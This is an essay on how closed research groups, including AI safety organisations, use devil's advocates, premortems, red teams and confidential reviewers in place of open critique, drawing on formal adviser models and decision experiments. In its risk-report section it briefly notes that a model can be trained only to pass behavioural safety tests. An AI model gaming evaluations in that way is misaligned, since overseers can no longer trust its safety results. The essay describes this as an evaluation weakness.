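# Confidential red-teaming and outside review of research agendas in closed groups

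## What closed research groups lose, and what they put in its place

Researchers usually expose their work to criticism by publishing it, but *closed groups* keep their plans, results or reasoning from most outsiders. These groups include weapons laboratories, companies and several organisations that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). A closed group often withholds its *research agenda*, meaning its choice of problems and methods and its reasons for expecting useful results from them. It therefore gives up *open critique*, which is public criticism of published work by anyone who wants to offer it. To compensate, the group may appoint a member to argue against the plan, ask the team to imagine that the project has failed, or employ people to attack the plan from inside. It may also show the work to outsiders who sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to pass on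 what they see.

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) thought that people who never meet an opponent stop understanding their own opinions. Where real opponents had disappeared, he wanted teachers to replace them with "some contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a learner as hard as a convinced opponent would. His examples were the Socratic dialogues and the disputations of medieval schools, which he thought his own age had lost.

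### Why a group keeps its agenda secret

Some groups keep their research closed because the findings are dangerous. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two AI companies, announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The statement also gave the usual argument for openness in cryptography: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." A research agenda that only a few colleagues may read has had little of this testing.

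The danger can also be much less definite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". He explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for each quantity, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so an alignment insight of that sort would be safe to share. Probability theory was central to the discovery of methods that recognise a cat in a photograph, though it cannot do this by itself. MIRI's staff could not tell in advance which sort of insight they would find, and one of the second sort might speed up the technology they feared. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition,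 AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness. For the same reason as MIRI, the AI safety company Conjecture requires staff to mark every project as secret, private or public under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*.

Soares also thought that secrecy would improve the research. His colleagues reported that they thought more freely in private, where they did not have to work out how an idea might be misused before exploring it, and that they saved time on exposition. The evidence for this was their own impression, but a case for openness has to show that its benefits outweigh this one.

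The other common motives for secrecy are state security and commercial advantage, and a group's motive largely determines whom it can admit as a critic. A group that fears the spread of a dangerous idea must worry about every additional reader, even a friendly one. A company protecting a product worries most about its competitors, which employ many of the people best able to find flaws in its work. Cotra (2026), an outside evaluator of AI companies, observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that rivals find it very hard, socially and legally, to share details in private. Their researchers learn from each other mainly through public papers and reports.

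Soares expected MIRI's policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder and to reduce scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. He planned to offset some of the harm to recruiting, but thought the group would probably not offset any of the lost feedback. He did not think the existing exchange with outsiders was very valuable, though, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood what the research was for. This is also a fair point against open critique, since readers who misunderstand a programme's purpose are unlikely to find its real faults.

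### What open critique supplies

Open critique does several jobs at once, and a substitute may do one of them well and another not at all.

Publication brings many critics, and the philosopher Helen Longino thinks they are needed for more than catching mistakes. On her view, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which ultimately rest on assumptions for which nobody has evidence. She holds that the only check on these is critical exchange within and between scientific communities. Colleagues who share an assumption may never notice it, so an additional critic is most useful when he or she comes from outside the group.

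The group does not choose these critics, either. Cotra points out that scientists outside the AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain far less than employees do from moving fast. A *hand-picked critic*, a reviewer whom the group under review has chosen, paid or given access, may lack that independence. The reviewer's judgment or published findings may drift towards the group's interests, which is called *capture*. Data from other fields where those under review choose their reviewers give some idea of how large this risk is.

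Many of the critics believe the objections they raise. Mill insisted that a person must hear objections "from persons who actually believe them", because a teacher who reports the other side's case will not do his utmost for it. Psychologists make the same distinction between *authentic dissent*, from someone who holds the opposing view, and *assigned dissent*, from someone whose role requires it. Charlan Nemeth, who has studied dissent for much of her career, told Ilaria Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people think less about the same information when it comes from someone playing a part. She and others have tested this claim in experiments.

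Critics of published work also have more time to find errors. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield reported a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics took twelve years to debunk the claim. A reviewer with two weeks' access to the files would have been unlikely to debunk it.

When research is open, critics' objections stay on a public record, so a group that ignores them damages its reputation. Mill asked how anyone could know that an objection had been answered well if the objectors had no chance to show otherwise. Longino makes a similar demand in her four conditions for effective criticism. A community needs venues for criticism, public standards of argument, visible changes of belief in response to critics, and a "tempered" equality of intellectual authority, which Lee and Schunn explain as authority that varies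 with a person's ability and education. As Lee and Schunn stress, these are conditions on communities and their procedures, so individual members cannot meet them by being scrupulous. A closed group can easily set up a venue for criticism, but equality of authority is harder to arrange while the group alone decides who speaks and what happens afterwards.

Open critique often falls short in practice. Referees disagree about the same manuscript and favour conventional work, scientists seldom try to replicate published results, and results that others have contradicted continue to circulate. A closed group's substitute therefore only has to match the criticism the group would have received in the open, which may be very little for an obscure programme.

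Isolation may even do some good. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who share evidence about rival hypotheses through a network. They settled on the correct hypothesis most often, though slowly, when each heard from only two neighbours. When everyone heard from everyone, an early run of misleading evidence could lead the whole community to drop the better hypothesis. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner later showed that this danger almost vanishes when the network is larger or the hypotheses differ more in merit. Zollman's result is also a weak defence of secrecy, because even in his sparsest network every scientist hears from others.

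### The four substitutes

A *devil's advocate* is a group member appointed to argue against the favoured plan, whatever he or she believes. In *dialectical inquiry*, a more elaborate method, people build a second, opposed plan and debate it against the first.

In a *premortem*, the whole team assumes that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. Explaining a future event as though it had already happened is called *prospective hindsight*. Nemeth described to Schlitz a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital that is between a premortem and a devil's advocate. Once the firm has decided to buy a stock, it requires someone to spend several days on a memo explaining why the decision is wrong, and then to defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth thought this was about as close to authentic dissent as a firm could get without a dissenter. When Schlitz asked how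 it had affected the firm's performance, Nemeth described its effect on thinking and gave no figures.

An *agenda red team*'s job is to show how a group's research plan or safety argument could fail. AI companies more often use "red-teaming" to mean searching for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. Testers can do that perfectly even if the plan behind the model is mistaken.

A *confidential reviewer* is an outsider who sees non-public work under a nondisclosure agreement. These reviewers sometimes publish a report, but the group may have a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove material from the report before it is published.

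| Substitute | Many critics | Critics the group did not choose | Sincere disagreement | Time to dig | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Lost: usually one person | Lost | Lost, unless the appointee happens to have doubts | Mostly lost: often the length of a meeting | Lost |
| Premortem | Partly kept: the whole team, but nobody else | Lost | Partly kept: members can slip real doubts into the exercise | Lost: usually one session | Lost |
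| Agenda red team | Partly kept: a handful of people | Lost where the group's leaders appoint it | Partly kept: depends on whether the group recruits doubters | Kept, if the work is a full-time job | Lost, unless the group publishes the findings |
| Confidential reviewer | Mostly lost: one person or a small team | Partly kept: an outsider, but one whom the group admits | Kept, if the reviewer really disagrees | Partly kept: as long as access lasts | Partly kept: a report, subject to any redaction right |

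These entries follow from the definitions, and a group can improve on some of them. It could let a funder choose its reviewers or fill its red team with known sceptics. But even a group that used all four substitutes would be weak in the first two columns, because few people would judge the work and the group would have picked most of them.

### Papers, risk reports and agendas

How much this matters depends on what the critics are reviewing. With a paper, they ask whether it is correct. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. One of the three is dated September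 18, so it was inside the company for more than two weeks before release and was withdrawn about a day after. The timing suggests that outside readers found the error, but OpenAI's own staff may have caught it. The case does illustrate how little a critic of a proof needs to share with its author, since a sign is either right or wrong. Mill made an exception for mathematics for this reason, writing that "all the argument is on one side."

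A *risk report* is an AI company's written argument about how dangerous its current models and practices are. To judge whether the evidence supports the company's safety claim, critics need access to that evidence and a claim specific enough to test. Cotra finds that specific claims are lacking as often as access is. In her judgment, AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and the field has no settled method of measurement. A company may report that its model scores well on a behavioural test when training has only taught the model to pass such tests. Cotra recommends publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outsiders can also judge the evaluators and notice when a company has chosen an overly friendly one.

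Reviewing an agenda means judging whether the group has chosen the right problem and the right method, which is harder than checking a paper or a safety claim. Suppose a closed group plans to spend six years on a vaccine that attacks a protein its members believe the virus cannot alter. A reviewer of the group's first paper can check whether the antibodies bind to the protein, and a reviewer of its safety claim can ask whether the animal tests justify the proposed dose. The agenda's reviewer thinks that the virus can alter the protein and that the money should go to antiviral drugs. The group replies that she is generalising from other viruses. Both sides have read the same studies. Two years later there is no vaccine, which she counts as evidence for her view and the group considers normal at that stage of a six-year plan. If the group gives in and switches to drugs, nobody will find out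 whether the vaccine would have worked.

Showing that the vaccine will probably fail would not settle the matter either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community does best when some members pursue unpromising strategies, and that whether one more person should join them depends partly on how many people already work on each strategy. A closed group makes this calculation unreliable for outsiders, because they cannot count people whose work they do not know about.

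In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the researchers in MIRI's secret programme expected the work to fail soon, but he conceded that outsiders would have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from concrete demonstrations. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he reported that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the group's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy may not have contributed, since open programmes fail too. But if the programme's director could not say after three years what had gone wrong, a reviewer could hardly have proved to him at the start what would go wrong.

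### What counts as working

People who say that a premortem or an outside review "works" may mean that it finds more flaws. Flaws are easy to count, but the count is also easy to inflate. A reviewer who gives the vaccine group forty objections, nearly all trivial, scores well but may have made the one about the protein easy to miss. Somebody also has to decide which objections are valid, and when the review is of a research agenda, people disagree about exactly that.

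They may mean instead that the group makes better decisions, which is presumably what it wants. Experimenters can measure this by setting a problem to which they already know the best answer. Nobody has such an answer for a real research agenda, and the outcome, if there ever is one, depends on luck and execution as well as the choice.

Or they may mean only that people become less sure of the plan. A researcher can measure that in minutes by asking the team how confident it is before and after the procedure. But the drop is an improvement only if the team was too confident, and a procedure that lowers confidence in good and bad plans alike doesn't help anyone choose between them. Studies of the four substitutes differ in which of these effects they measure, so success on one does not show success on another. By 2020 MIRI's senior staff had lost confidence in their programme and begun to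 change course. They had not identified the flaw, many of them still had some hope for the theory, and whether the change was an improvement depends on how the abandoned work would have turned out.

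## Formal models of appointed and hand-picked critics

Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how decision-makers should choose advisers and interpret their advice. These models share the idea that a critic's verdict is informative only if it would probably have been different had the plan been better or worse, so praise from a reviewer who praises every plan is uninformative.

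Outsiders depend the most on a reviewer's verdict alone. A closed group's leaders can read and check the reviewer's reasons, but a funder who isn't allowed to see the agenda often learns only whether the reviewer approved it.

### What a friend's verdict is worth

Suppose half of all research agendas are flawed. An independent reviewer objects to 70% of the flawed agendas and 20% of the sound ones. A friendly reviewer, who gives the group the benefit of the doubt, objects to only 30% of the flawed agendas and 5% of the sound ones. These figures are made up, though researchers have measured the leniency of hand-picked reviewers in other fields.

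Out of 1,000 agendas, the independent reviewer endorses 150 flawed and 400 sound ones. A reader who knows only that she endorsed an agenda should put the chance of a flaw at 150 in 550, or about 27%. The same calculation, known as Bayes' rule, gives the chance of a flaw in the other cases.

| Reviewer | Endorses | Chance of a flaw after an endorsement | Objects to | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
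|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 flawed, 400 sound | 27% | 350 flawed, 100 sound | 78% |
| Friendly | 350 flawed, 475 sound | 42% | 150 flawed, 25 sound | 86% |

The friend's praise barely changes the reader's starting estimate of 50%, but his objection is stronger evidence than hers. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, built a theory of political advice around this asymmetry. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied it to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader about a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

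Calvert assumed only that advice is imperfect and that the decision maker maximises utility. He found that it can be rational to seek out advisers who lean one's own way, even if their advice is no easier to get. The made-up figures show how. Suppose the group's leader thinks that dropping a sound agenda would be four times as bad as pursuing a flawed one. She should then drop an agenda only if the chance of a flaw is above 80%. An objection from the independent reviewer puts that chance at 78%, so she would carry on whatever the reviewer said. An objection from the friend puts it above 80%, so she would drop the agenda. If she thought the two mistakes equally bad, the independent reviewer would be more useful, because following the reviewer's verdicts gives the right decision on 750 of the 1,000 agendas, against 625 for the friend's.

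A leader who chooses advisers in this way will mostly hear agreement, because the friend endorses more than four agendas in five. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, showed that a preference for like-minded advisers tends to reinforce a person's existing beliefs, and that the resulting bias can become permanent if information takes money or effort to get. A leader can therefore choose advisers sensibly for each decision and still keep the group wrong for a long time.

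Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work with a model of how favourable an adviser should be toward a project whose true value he already knows. Suppose the value lies anywhere between −10 and +10 with equal probability, and the adviser recommends the project if its value plus his own liking for it is above zero. When his liking is 2, a recommendation implies an average value of 4 and a warning implies −6. When his liking is 6, the averages are 2 and −8, so his recommendation is weaker evidence for the project and his warning is stronger evidence against it. A policy maker whose own liking is 2 does best with the first adviser, because he recommends exactly the projects she would approve if she knew their value. An adviser who liked the project more than she did would sometimes recommend it when she would want to reject it.

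Letterie and Swank then added a parliament that has to approve the project. If the decisive member's liking is −5, a recommendation that implies a value of 4 will not win the vote, but one from an adviser whose liking is −1 implies 5.5 and will win it. The policy maker therefore has a reason to consult someone more sceptical than she is, even though this gives her somewhat worse information. A closed group has the same problem with its funders, since the reviewer who is most useful to its leaders may not convince anyone else.

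All of this depends on the reader knowing how friendly the reviewer is, which outsiders usually have to guess. A reader who thinks the reviewer is independent goes to 27% after an endorsement, while one who thinks the group has completely captured the reviewer stays at 50%. Richard Suen (2025) found in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* that when people disagree about a source's bias, their opinions can move further apart as they read the same reports.

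Competition among reviewers may not help. In *Market for Proxy Advice*, Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025) modelled the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, and found that competing firms slant their advice towards the average customer's preferences. If the customer is the group under review, the advice would presumably favour the group. This favouritism may hurt even the group. In *The Perils of Friendly Oversight*, Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón (2022) showed that a reviewer who favours a proposal can reduce its chance of approval, because its proponents no longer have to work as hard on its quality. This happens when the proponents are easy to motivate and the alternative to their proposal is not too attractive.

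### Several reviewers, and the reviews nobody sees

One endorsement is weak evidence, so a group might try collecting several. If three independent reviewers make unrelated mistakes, all three will endorse a flawed agenda only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and a sound one 51% of the time. If all three endorse an agenda, the chance that it is flawed falls to 5%.

Reviewers who trained together and read the same papers tend to miss the same flaws. If three reviewers always agree, their combined verdicts are no more informative than one. In an intermediate case, half the time they all repeat a single opinion shared across their network, and the rest of the time each judges alone.

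| Unanimous endorsements | Chance of a flaw if mistakes are unrelated | If the network shares one opinion half the time | If the reviewers always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 25% | 27% |

In the middle column, ten endorsements are less reassuring than three. Ten people who judged independently would all endorse a sound agenda only about 11% of the time, so when all ten endorse an agenda, they are more likely to be repeating a shared opinion.

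One outside reviewer can be more useful than any number of additional friendly ones. After endorsements from three friendly reviewers who always agree, the chance of a flaw is still 42%, and a fourth from the same network would not change it. An endorsement from one reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs would lower it to 22%. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, studied a similar choice between an adviser who shares the leader's views but whose information may overlap with hers, and a more biased one who has independent information. In a later version of the paper, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) found that a leader who has been consulting both may need to drop the like-minded adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful, so adding a friendly reviewer to a panel can do harm.

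The group can also choose which reviews to publish. Suppose it approaches up to three independent reviewers in turn, stops at the first endorsement and publishes only that. It will get an endorsement for 99% of sound agendas and 66% of flawed ones, so an agenda with a published endorsement has a 40% chance of being flawed. Even though the reviewer was honest, a reader who did not know about the earlier attempts would estimate that chance at 27%. With up to ten attempts, the chance rises to 49%, which makes the endorsement almost worthless.

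Readers can protect themselves by treating silence as bad news, but only if they know that a review took place. If they know that the group commissioned one review and would have published praise, silence is as bad as an objection, and their estimate should rise to 78%. If security rules keep half of all reviews secret, whatever the verdict, it should rise only to 59%. A group with a bad review can then hide among those with a legitimate reason to say nothing, and those groups attract suspicion they do not deserve. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes the same problem in a model of expert advice. When a decision maker knows that an expert leans towards high estimates, she takes his silence as a sign that the truth is low, and she makes a worse decision if he had simply found out nothing. A group could reduce the problem by announcing each review before it starts,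 though some groups would consider even that too revealing.

### Why employees agree with the boss

The reviewers in these examples say what they think, but an employee whose boss judges his work has a reason not to. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) derived this conformity from how firms pay people. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the model using a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. She has a rough estimate and wants an employee to work out a better one. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the number, she can reward his effort only by how close his answer comes to hers. An employee with some idea of her estimate will then shift his answer towards it. If his own work points to 10 and he suspects she thinks 4, reporting 8 will probably pay him better than reporting 10.

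Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up performance pay altogether, so that its workers have no reason to be dishonest, although they then also have less reason to work. Ewerhart and Schmitz disputed that this trade-off is necessary in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They showed that under a suitable contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully.

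Prendergast's crucial assumption is that no one finds out in time who was right, and research agendas often come close to this. A director who has to assess a sceptical employee after one year of a six-year programme has little to go on except her own view of the programme. Some objections are also insincere. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* models people who defy an instruction in order to look able, which can work when only they know how good their information is. In a group that admires dissent, an objection may therefore be less informative than it seems.

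### Paying advocates for opposite sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave the main theoretical argument for assigned dissent. In its model, restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker hires people to look for evidence. She cannot verify how hard they look or write a contract that depends on what they find, so she can pay them only according to her final decision.

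The vaccine group could be choosing between switching to antiviral drugs, doubling the vaccine programme and carrying on as before. Suppose there is a one-half probability that a good reason to switch exists and, independently, a one-half probability that a good reason to double exists. A search for either reason takes one unit of effort and finds the reason half the time if it exists, so a search succeeds one time in four. If the group has evidence for both changes or for neither, it carries on as before.

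A single investigator who earns a bonus for any change will not willingly search both sides. Once he has found a reason to switch, finding a reason to double would only cancel it and lose him the bonus. Even if he had to commit to both searches in advance, the group would have to offer him a bonus of 8 units, an average payment of 3 units for work that costs him 2. With two advocates, each searching one side and earning a bonus only if that side wins, the group needs to pay just 2 units on average for the same two searches.

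The way advocates are rewarded affects whether they keep searching. Beniers and colleagues let the search run for two rounds. If the advocate for drugs finds evidence in the first, the advocate for the vaccine can no longer win and can at best bring the decision back to no change. If that outcome earns him nothing, he stops looking. To keep both advocates searching, the group in the example has to pay each of them 12 units for a win and 6 for no change, so it sometimes pays them for doing nothing. It is cheaper to let one advocate finish before the other starts and to base the second one's reward on what the first found, but this takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

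The usual devil's advocate earns the same salary whether or not the plan survives. In this model, such a person would not search at all and could only repeat objections the group already knew. The model leaves out pride and reputation, which real appointees may also care about. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how much appointing a devil's advocate achieves. Still, the model suggests that giving someone the title is not enough. A group could instead pay for each valid objection, but the group and the critic would seldom agree on which objections to a research agenda were valid.

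Sincere critics may be a cheaper solution. *Partisan Advocates* extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model and concludes that a decision maker pays less to hire partisans than impartial agents. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) deals with advisers who care about the outcome but cannot be paid. The best policy in that case is to respond more strongly to the advisers' evidence than the evidence alone would justify. A closed group could do something similar by promising to pause a project after any well-supported objection. It would sometimes pause a good project, and the promise would not motivate an appointee who did not care about the outcome.

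### Hiring someone who disagrees

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, asked whether a leader should hire an adviser who disagrees with her even if he is no more able than anyone else. In their model, both want a decision that matches the facts, but they start with different beliefs about them, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but cannot fake it.

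If the adviser's effort were fixed, the leader should choose someone who agrees with her, because he would have no reason to hide anything. When the adviser decides how hard to work, disagreement becomes useful because it gives him more reason to look for evidence. Suppose he thinks the right decision is 2 units away from the leader's, and that his loss is the square of the error. Without evidence, he expects a loss of 4 from the disagreement. If they both gave the evidence as much weight as their prior beliefs, it would halve the gap and cut that loss to 1. Finding the evidence would therefore reduce his expected loss by 3, in addition to what he gains from reducing uncertainty. An adviser who already agreed with the leader would gain only from reducing uncertainty.

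The disagreeing adviser also has a reputation to protect. The leader knows that he would hide evidence against his own view, so when he reports nothing, she moves away from that view. If a known critic of the vaccine programme reports nothing, for example, she becomes more favourable to the programme. The adviser works harder to avoid this.

The leader must weigh the adviser's extra effort against the evidence the adviser hides. Che and Kartik proved that a sufficiently small disagreement is always worth having, since the adviser then hides very little, but they did not prove this for large disagreements. The benefit also shrinks when evidence is weak, as it often is for a research agenda. If evidence has a weight of one tenth and prior beliefs nine tenths, the evidence narrows the gap only from 2 units to 1.8, and the motive to persuade is 0.76 instead of 3.

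A critic who merely wants a different outcome is less useful. If he shares the leader's beliefs but would prefer a decision 2 units higher whatever the facts, he does not expect evidence to bring her closer to him, so he has no motive to persuade her. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates do work hard for a side they need not believe in, but they search for evidence that can only help that side, whereas Che and Kartik's adviser investigates a question whose answer may go either way. Paying people to object may therefore work better for finding a definite error in an argument than for finding out whether an uncertain line of research will succeed.

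Che and Kartik's model also gives a reason not to let the critic decide. An adviser with the authority to decide can act on his prior belief and no longer needs evidence to convince anyone. In their model, the leader does better by choosing an adviser who disagrees with her somewhat and keeping the decision herself. This depends on her changing her mind when the evidence calls for it. If she never does, the critic has as little reason to search for evidence as an unpaid devil's advocate.

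### Dissent among the people who do the work

An employee who disagrees can influence a decision without writing a critique. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, modelled an informed decision maker who selects a project and an implementer, possibly uninformed, who carries it out. Both have personal preferences among projects. If the vaccine group's staff love vaccines as much as their director does, they will work hard on one whatever the evidence, so she can choose one simply because she likes vaccines. If they prefer drugs, they will work hard on a vaccine only when they think it likely to succeed. She then has more reason to follow the evidence, and her choice of a vaccine is more credible to them because they know she risked losing their effort by making it. But staff who would rather work on something else are less motivated, even when the director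 has chosen well.

The model assumes that the project needs the dissenters' effort, which gives them leverage over the group. An outside reviewer lacks this leverage, and so does an appointed critic whom the leaders can ignore while everyone else carries out the plan.

Closed groups may find it hard to recruit dissenters of either kind, even if they sincerely want to. In *Mutual Admiration Clubs*, Wing Suen (2008) pointed out that people use their own beliefs to judge who is well informed, so they rate those who agree with them as better informed. In his model, people sort themselves into like-minded groups, each of which believes itself superior. A director who tried to hire the best-informed critic would therefore tend to choose someone who already agreed with her.

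## Experiments on devil's advocates and structured debate

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a devil's advocate on a fixed salary does no work. Real people usually make some effort when a researcher gives them the role, and management researchers have tested whether that effort improves decisions. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since 1969. Much of this research compared the two methods with each other, and some studies had no comparison group without a critic, so the evidence on whether a critic is better than none is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

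### How the two procedures work

Mason (1969) introduced dialectical inquiry to business planning in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. He wanted a method that would expose the assumptions under a plan and suggest better ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes his trial of it in a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how to run it. A close deadline left no time to test the camps' assumptions. Mason presented the case for each plan himself, using the company's ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every figure could support either side. The executives had thought they were arguing about the data. Once they saw that they disagreed about assumptions, they wrote a new plan.

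Mason had no second company for comparison, so the executives might have reached the same plan by arguing in the usual way. He also started with two camps that believed in their plans, whereas most later researchers had to create the disagreement themselves.

*Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes how experimenters typically do this. They split the group in two. In dialectical inquiry, one half writes down its assumptions and derives recommendations from them, while the other half receives opposing assumptions and works out what follows from them. The halves debate at length, and then the whole group has to agree on one set of assumptions and one plan. In the vaccine group, one half would assume that the virus cannot alter the protein, and the other would assume that it can and would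 probably recommend antiviral drugs.

In devil's advocacy, the first half draws up its assumptions and recommendations alone, and the second half then looks for faults in both. The first half revises its plan wherever it thinks the criticism is valid, and the exchange continues until both halves accept the result. The vaccine group's critics would attack the evidence that the protein cannot change, but they would not have to propose an alternative. Supporters of devil's advocacy expect this to cause less bitterness, because people become less attached to a critique than to their own plan. But if the critique persuades the group, it has no other plan ready.

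### A dispute over what counts as debate

In many of the early experiments, participants read a critique rather than hearing one from a live critic. Richard Cosier and his colleagues gave some participants an expert's plan alone, others the plan with a written critique, and others the plan with a counterplan. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* compared written versions of these materials with videotaped ones.

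Simko describes two of Cosier's experiments. In the first, 84 business students made a series of predictions using advice that sometimes conflicted. They found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate. A closed group that asks its staff whether the devil's advocate was useful could easily be misled in the same way.

In the second, 108 undergraduates each managed a small simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices and advertising in one of three markets. In all three, students who received a plan with a critique earned more than those who received the plan alone or with a counterplan. In two of the markets, they also earned more than students who received no planning advice. This is some of the better evidence for devil's advocacy, because profit does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

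Ian Mitroff, who had developed dialectical inquiry with Mason, objected that Cosier had not tested it. Cosier's students read two documents and never debated them, while Mitroff saw the method as a way for people with a stake in the decision, "not naive subjects", to discover new options by arguing. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants received the material affected the results, which cast doubt on how earlier researchers had set up both methods.

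Mitroff's objection also limits what Cosier's results imply for devil's advocacy. The results are a fair guide to groups whose appointed critic writes a memo that the leaders read alone, but a poorer one to groups whose critic argues with the planners in a meeting, where the planners can reply and the critic can press the point.

### Better decisions, less willing groups

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan revived the argument in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups of business students discussed a case about a company using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, which Roberto (2001) describes in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* as a free exchange of ideas in which members look for common ground and a solution everyone can accept. Judges who taught and researched management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions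 behind them.

According to Simko, the judges rated the groups that had used either conflict method higher on both counts. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more inclined to accept their group's decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing groups with their own members. Groups that used either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. Simko adds that they also did better than their best member, while the consensus groups showed no significant advantage over their average or best member. If this is right, an appointed critic helps mainly by drawing out what people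 in the room already know. That is useful to a closed group whose junior staff keep their doubts to themselves, but it would do little about an assumption everybody shares, which was Longino's reason for wanting outside critics.

The loss of acceptance may matter more in research than in a classroom, since the people who lose the argument often have to carry out the plan. Several later experimenters found a similar drawback. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005), online groups that used dialectical inquiry thought they had examined the problem more deeply than consensus groups did, but their decisions were no more effective and their members were less willing to accept them. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups that talked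 freely, but had more personal friction. They warned that this friction could make the chosen solution harder to implement.

Participants are not always more satisfied with consensus, though. When Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design in *The Boundaries Extended*, with a computerised business game instead of a written case, participants were more satisfied with the two conflict methods. The experiment was small, with four groups of students and two of managers for each method. Its main result is also hard to interpret. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on plant and on research and development, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning, but higher spending is an improvement only if it pays off.

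In his dissertation, Simko tested a way to reduce the friction with undergraduates, business students and managers. Each half of a group writes a plan, then swaps and argues for the other half's plan. Groups that swapped plans performed about as well as groups using dialectical inquiry, and both did better than consensus groups, but the groups that swapped felt less conflict. The procedure takes few resources, so a group with two factions could try it, although one dissertation is not strong evidence that it works.

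### The critic's manner and the group's ability

Joseph Valacich and Charles Schwenk compared "carping" devil's advocates, who find fault with everything, with "objective" ones, who question a plan's assumptions without hostility. They reasoned that a critic's manner affects what a group does with the criticism. Experimenters can script that manner, but in an organisation it depends on who is appointed. In another experiment, their *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* compared groups that met face to face with groups that communicated by computer. According to Tung and Quaddus's summary of the results, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan.

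Results also depend on the group's members. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task. They grouped together participants of similar *cognitive complexity*, roughly the capacity to see a problem from several sides and connect them. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but they took longer. Low-complexity groups using devil's advocacy produced worse recommendations and had less equal participation than any of the other groups.

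All 25 groups used one method or the other, so Stone and colleagues could not show whether either was better than having no critic. They also had only about six groups for each combination of method and complexity. Still, their result is a reason not to treat devil's advocacy as a safe default, because some groups may find a plan's faults without being able to repair them. Research groups presumably select for the sort of thinking that Stone and colleagues measured, so this should be less of a problem for them.

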